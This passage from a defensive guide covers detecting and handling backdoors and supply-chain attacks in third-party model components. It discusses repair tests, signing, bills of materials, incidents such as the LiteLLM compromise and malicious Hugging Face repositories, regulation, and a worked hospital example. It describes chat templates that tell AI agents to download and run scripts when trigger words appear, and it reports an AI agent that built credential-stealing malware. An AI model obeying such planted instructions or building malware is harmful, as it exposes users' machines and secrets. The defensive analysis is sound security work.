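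None of the published repairs has been shown to pass all the tests. DEFUSE's purifier reduced BadCLIP's attack success rate to zero, but only 28.4% of the purified pictures got the right label, so it fails the third test. The fine-tuned SAM 2 fails the second test. MIMIC's best results might pass the second and fifth, but its evaluation doesn't cover the third, fourth or sixth.

The adopter should also limit the number of repair attempts, because each additional attempt gives an ineffective repair another chance to pass by luck. If an ineffective repair has a 5% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two attempts with different methods are a reasonable limit. If the second fails, the adopter should replace the component or do without the feature that needs it.

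An adopter who suspects a backdoor but hasn't found its trigger can't complete the first test. Fine-tuning or distillation may still reduce the risk. That may be enough for a photo-tagging service, as long as the adopter keeps treating the component as suspect. If a hidden failure could injure someone, the adopter should replace the component without waiting to find the trigger.

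## Deciding whether to accept a third-party component

Replacing a suspect component helps only if the adopter has good reason to trust the new one. Part of that trust can be based on provenance, the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The rest has to be based on testing, because a file with a flawless record can still contain a backdoor.

### Hashes, signatures and file formats

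Hashes can identify known bad files as well as confirm good ones. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (November 2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled five malicious repositories, but that one of the files, identified by its hash, was still available under a different name on Ollama, another model hub. However, a file that matches no known bad hash may not have been examined by anyone.

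The adopter should get the expected hash from somewhere other than the hub that supplies the file, since an intruder at the hub could change both the file and the hash. Intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and stole internal credentials. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

A digital signature links the hash to the signer's identity. The main scheme for models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from an industry group that works on open-source security. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the publisher's software hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. The adopter's software then recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

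The adopter has to specify whose signature to expect, for example as an input to the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. If the adopter copies that identity from an impostor's page, the impostor's file will pass verification. OpenSSF also supports self-signed certificates, which prove little unless the adopter received the certificate by a trustworthy route.

A valid signature shows only who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. If a publisher plants a backdoor in an encoder before signing it, the signature is still valid.

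Model signing is still new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, and the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still labels the software "Alpha". NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Many honest publishers don't sign anything, so a missing signature is weak evidence of tampering.

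Python's pickle format, which older PyTorch files use, can run code when someone loads the file, as Verma and Patel describe in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. Safetensors, the usual alternative, avoids this by storing only the weights and a short description of them, but an encoder's weights can still contain a backdoor. A model also needs configuration files, and 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports a warning from the firm Spectrum Security that attackers can still tamper with those.

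### Bills of materials and training records

A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software. SPDX, a common standard for such lists, has an AI profile that covers a model's name, version, authors, datasets, origin and software dependencies. SPDX and a rival standard, CycloneDX, both record a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it, according to Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an individual submission that is not an adopted standard.

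A bill of materials is the publisher's own account, so a dishonest publisher can leave the poisoned dataset off the list. Signing the list would prove only who wrote it. The list is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used encoder, a hospital with good records can find every system built on it within minutes.

Records of training data have the same weakness, and they help only if they also cover later changes to the weights. An attacker who alters an encoder after pretraining, as in BadEncoder, can publish a complete and truthful record of clean pretraining data. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described signed datasets and tamper-proof metadata as future goals.

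| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed | Whether that file was clean |
| Signature | A particular identity released these files, unchanged | Whether the signer trained the model honestly, or lost the key |
| Weight-only format | Loading the weights file doesn't run code | Code and configuration in other files, and what the weights have learned |
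| Bill of materials | What the publisher says the model contains | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Training-data record | Which data someone could inspect or retrain on | Changes to the weights after training |

### How attackers have got in

LiteLLM is a library that lets an application call many language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web domain the company behind LiteLLM doesn't own.

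In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner. Their build system fetched Trivy without pinning the version and apparently received a compromised copy. That copy ran in an environment that also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers could then publish through the real project's account, so the package would have passed a check that it came from the right place.

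Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to the English health service, puts the quarantine nearly three hours after the upload. PyPI's longer period fits its download count better, because at LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installs a week, 40 minutes would bring only 60,000 to 80,000 installs, even if every one was a bad version. Anyone checking old installation logs should use the longest window.

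PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. The project's official Docker image, which fixes the version of every dependency, was unaffected. PyPI recommends lock files that record the hash of each package, and a "cooldown" that blocks packages less than, for example, three days old. Either measure would have stopped this attack for most users, though urgent security patches need an exception from the cooldown.

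Attackers have also imitated model publishers. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described a fake copy of an OpenAI model. The attacker copied the original description almost word for word but told users to run a loading script, which downloaded password-stealing malware on Windows. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks both figures were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The script took its commands from an outside web page, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the hash of any file in the repository.

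Hashes also don't protect an adopter who fetches a model by name alone without checking its hash. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* showed that when an author deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register the same name and publish under it. Automated systems that still request the old name then receive the new owner's files. Requesting an exact revision and checking its hash prevents this.

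In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (November 2026), Düzgün reported a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found the five malicious repositories that KIberblick followed up, which had 2,428 downloads between them. They used GGUF, a format for running language models on a personal computer. Two contained a Windows trojan after the model data. The attacker later changed their chat template, the text that the software puts around every prompt, so that the model printed a command for unpacking the trojan. Waiting three days before installing a model would not protect someone who keeps taking updates from a publisher like this.

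The other three repositories had templates containing instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. According to 黃, these instructions appeared only when the user's message contained particular words. By the definition used here, that is a backdoor with a trigger. Attackers put it on a public hub, but it was in a text template that anyone could read, and it required no change to the learned weights. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had already demonstrated the technique in research, including a way to show a clean template online while the download contains a different one. An adopter should therefore inspect the template in the downloaded file.

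The same month, the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model whose Python files stole credentials if the user allowed remote code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built it and that Hugging Face gave no warning about a second upload. The platform disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

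### Whether anyone has used a learned backdoor

These attackers stole credentials, copied a publisher's page, or put code and instructions in files that people would load. None of them had to train a model. In press reports, a "backdoor" on a model hub is usually malicious code like this, which gives someone access to a computer.

None of the incidents involved a backdoor learned in weights, but this does not rule out such backdoors outside research. The closest findings are the unintentional backdoors in a model trained on CC3M and Guardian's unconfirmed alerts about architectural backdoors.

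This record may mean that the threat is rare because attackers have easier options. Stolen passwords are valuable the same day, but someone who publishes a backdoored encoder has to wait for an adopter to deploy it and then get the trigger into its input. A backdoor makes sense for sabotage or for fooling a particular security camera, but most criminals would earn more from ordinary malware.

The other interpretation is that hardly anyone looks for learned backdoors. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI has examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, about 1.3%. But scans for dangerous code or file contents can't recognise a learned association between a traffic cone and an empty mask. Victims are also more likely to notice malware than a learned backdoor. The first user report of the LiteLLM attack came 79 minutes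 after the upload, whereas a hospital that lost a mask for a few seconds would probably attribute it to ordinary error.

Both readings can be true, and we can't tell from the incidents how common learned backdoors are. Scanning a random sample of public encoders would help estimate this. If a scanner that catches nearly every patch-trigger backdoor found none in 300 encoders, the true rate of such backdoors would probably be below 1%. That could still mean thousands of backdoored encoders on a large hub, and the survey would reveal little about triggers the scanner can't find.

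Adopters have good reason to check accounts, code and configuration first, because attacks through them are known to happen and the checks take little effort. How much to test for learned backdoors should depend mainly on how much harm a backdoor could do, since nobody has a reliable estimate of how often they occur.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

The US standards agency NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It distinguishes attacks that poison training data from those that alter the model itself, and it covers backdoors and supply-chain attacks. The mitigations it discusses include cleaning training data, reconstructing triggers, inspecting models, checking hashes and using safer file formats. It also stresses that current mitigations have limits. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so it is more useful for checking a test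 plan for obvious gaps than for deciding whether a component passed.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and of "pre-trained components used in training". The article doesn't prescribe a particular scan or a maximum attack success rate.

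The EU has postponed these duties. Its Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and The National Law Review gave the new dates that month as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which included medical devices when the Act passed in 2024. A hospital that modifies a model for its own use needs legal advice on whether the system is high-risk and whether the hospital takes on the provider's duties. Patients face the same risk before the deadlines, so the hospital in the next example doesn't wait for those dates.

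### A hospital chooses a segmenter

Suppose a hospital wants software to outline tumours in video from keyhole surgery. It finds a version of SAM 2 on a public hub. A university group has fine-tuned this version's image encoder and mask decoder on medical footage. The hospital has 200 annotated videos and can fine-tune a model. Surgeons will see the outline on a screen but decide for themselves where to cut. The results below are invented to illustrate the decisions.

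The hospital sets its acceptance criteria before downloading anything. It will accept the university's version only if, after fine-tuning, its mIoU is at least 0.02 higher than that of Meta's original. It will reject any model that misses tumours clearly more often than a matched reference model does.

**Source.** An engineer reaches the repository through a link in the group's published article and emails the group at its university address to check the hash. The group doesn't sign its models, but it confirms the hash and names the exact SAM 2 release it started from. The hospital records the revision and decides to continue, using that release as its reference model. It would stop if the group did not recognise the hash, if the repository account had recently changed owners, or if nobody could identify the original model, which the later comparisons depend on. Gaps in the training-data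 record are a smaller concern, since even a complete record couldn't show that the weights have no backdoor.

**Code.** The engineer loads the weights into Meta's code on an isolated machine with no patient data. Every entry in the file matches the model, and accuracy is close to the published figure, so the hospital discards the group's code. If the weights had worked only with that code, the hospital would have compared it line by line with Meta's and rejected the model over any change the group couldn't explain.

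**Component tests.** The hospital sets aside 60 of its videos for testing. On these, the university's version has an mIoU of 0.84 and Meta's original has 0.78. Swapping the encoders and decoders causes no larger drop than the same swap does with a model the hospital fine-tuned itself.

The engineer then collects the 31 frames in which only the university's version returns an empty mask. Of these, 22 contain smoke from a surgical tool. Smoke could be a trigger, so the engineer tests both models on smoky footage from other operations. The university's version loses the tumour in 6% of those frames and Meta's in 5%, so smoke is probably an ordinary difficulty for both. The engineer also tries coloured instrument tips, clips and on-screen text, which an attacker could expect to find in an operating theatre, but none of them makes a difference.

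The hospital decides to go on to fine-tuning. If the university's version had lost the tumour in 60% of smoky frames, the hospital would have rejected it at this point, whether the cause was an attack or an accident.

**Tests after fine-tuning.** The hospital fine-tunes both versions on its other 140 videos with the same settings. It then repeats the tests on the checkpoint it plans to deploy, following the test matrix described earlier. The university's version now scores 0.88 and Meta's 0.87. The lead has shrunk from 0.06 to 0.01, which is below the limit and, with 60 test videos, may be due to chance.

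The hospital chooses Meta's model. The university's version passed every test, but its gain is too small to justify trusting another supplier. If the university's version had kept its 0.05 lead and missed fewer tumours, the hospital could reasonably have accepted it, with close monitoring.

Meta's encoder is also a third-party component. The hospital can't inspect all the data it was trained on, and there is no earlier clean version to compare it with. The hospital therefore repeats the search for missing masks, with a segmenter from an unrelated source as the comparison.

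**Monitoring.** The unrelated segmenter also runs beside the chosen model during operations. The system raises an alert when the chosen model's mask disappears for a full second while the other model still finds the tumour. In a trial of 50 operations, with the outlines hidden from the surgeons, the system raises 12 alerts, few enough for staff to review by hand. They trace all 12 to smoke or an instrument blocking the view. Because attacks are rare, most alerts will be false, so staff look for features that recur.

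The hospital decides to show outlines in live operations, with a warning on the screen when an alert occurs. Fifty operations without a serious failure are limited evidence, since the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as about 6% per operation. The hospital would switch the outlines off if an unexplained feature recurred in the alerts or if alerts suddenly increased after a software update.

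**Rollback.** Going back to an earlier fine-tuned version would not help if the backdoor were in Meta's encoder, because both versions would contain it. The hospital's surgeons would instead operate without an outline, as they did before. Any surgeon can switch the outline off without permission, and the team practises doing so.

The hospital also records the model's hash and lists every machine that holds a copy, because removing a model from a hub doesn't delete existing copies. If an alert leads the engineers to suspect a trigger, they keep the model files and the video for investigation. They leave the outline off until they have ruled out a backdoor or replaced the encoder, and they attempt no more repairs than the stopping rule allows.

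### Low stakes, and adopters who cannot retrain

Two other adopters would make different choices. The hospital's press office wants to tag its archive of stock photographs, where a wrong tag wastes a few seconds of someone's time. A small clinic wants the same tumour outlines as the hospital but has no engineers or annotated videos.

| Step | Press office | Clinic that cannot retrain |
|---|---|---|
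| Source | A known publisher, an exact revision and a matching hash | The same, plus a named supplier who will answer questions and report problems |
| Code | Weight-only file, trusted code, isolated machine | The same, with an outside specialist if necessary |
| Tests | A few hundred ordinary photographs | Independent tests of the exact version on footage like the clinic's own, with a clean reference model |
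| Monitoring | A log of tags and occasional checks | A clinician confirms every outline before relying on it |
| Rollback | Delete the tags and run another model | Work without outlines |

The press office can skip most tests for learned backdoors, but not the checks on code. Malware that steals passwords does as much damage on a computer that tags photographs as on one that analyses scans, if both are on the same network. The decision to skip those tests would change if someone began using the tags for another purpose, such as finding photographs of patients that must stay private.

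Because the clinic doesn't fine-tune the model, it won't activate a backdoor like Dormant Backdoor. Tests of the delivered model also apply directly to the system in use, unless the supplier updates it without warning. But a backdoor that is already active will stay active, and the clinic can't train a matched reference to help find it.

If the supplier offers the model only as a web service, the clinic can't check hashes, inspect weights or swap components. It has to rely on the supplier's evidence and the outputs it sees. For outlining tumours, the clinic should decline a model that comes without independent tests against a clean reference or without notice of updates, even if it has a signed file and a long bill of materials.
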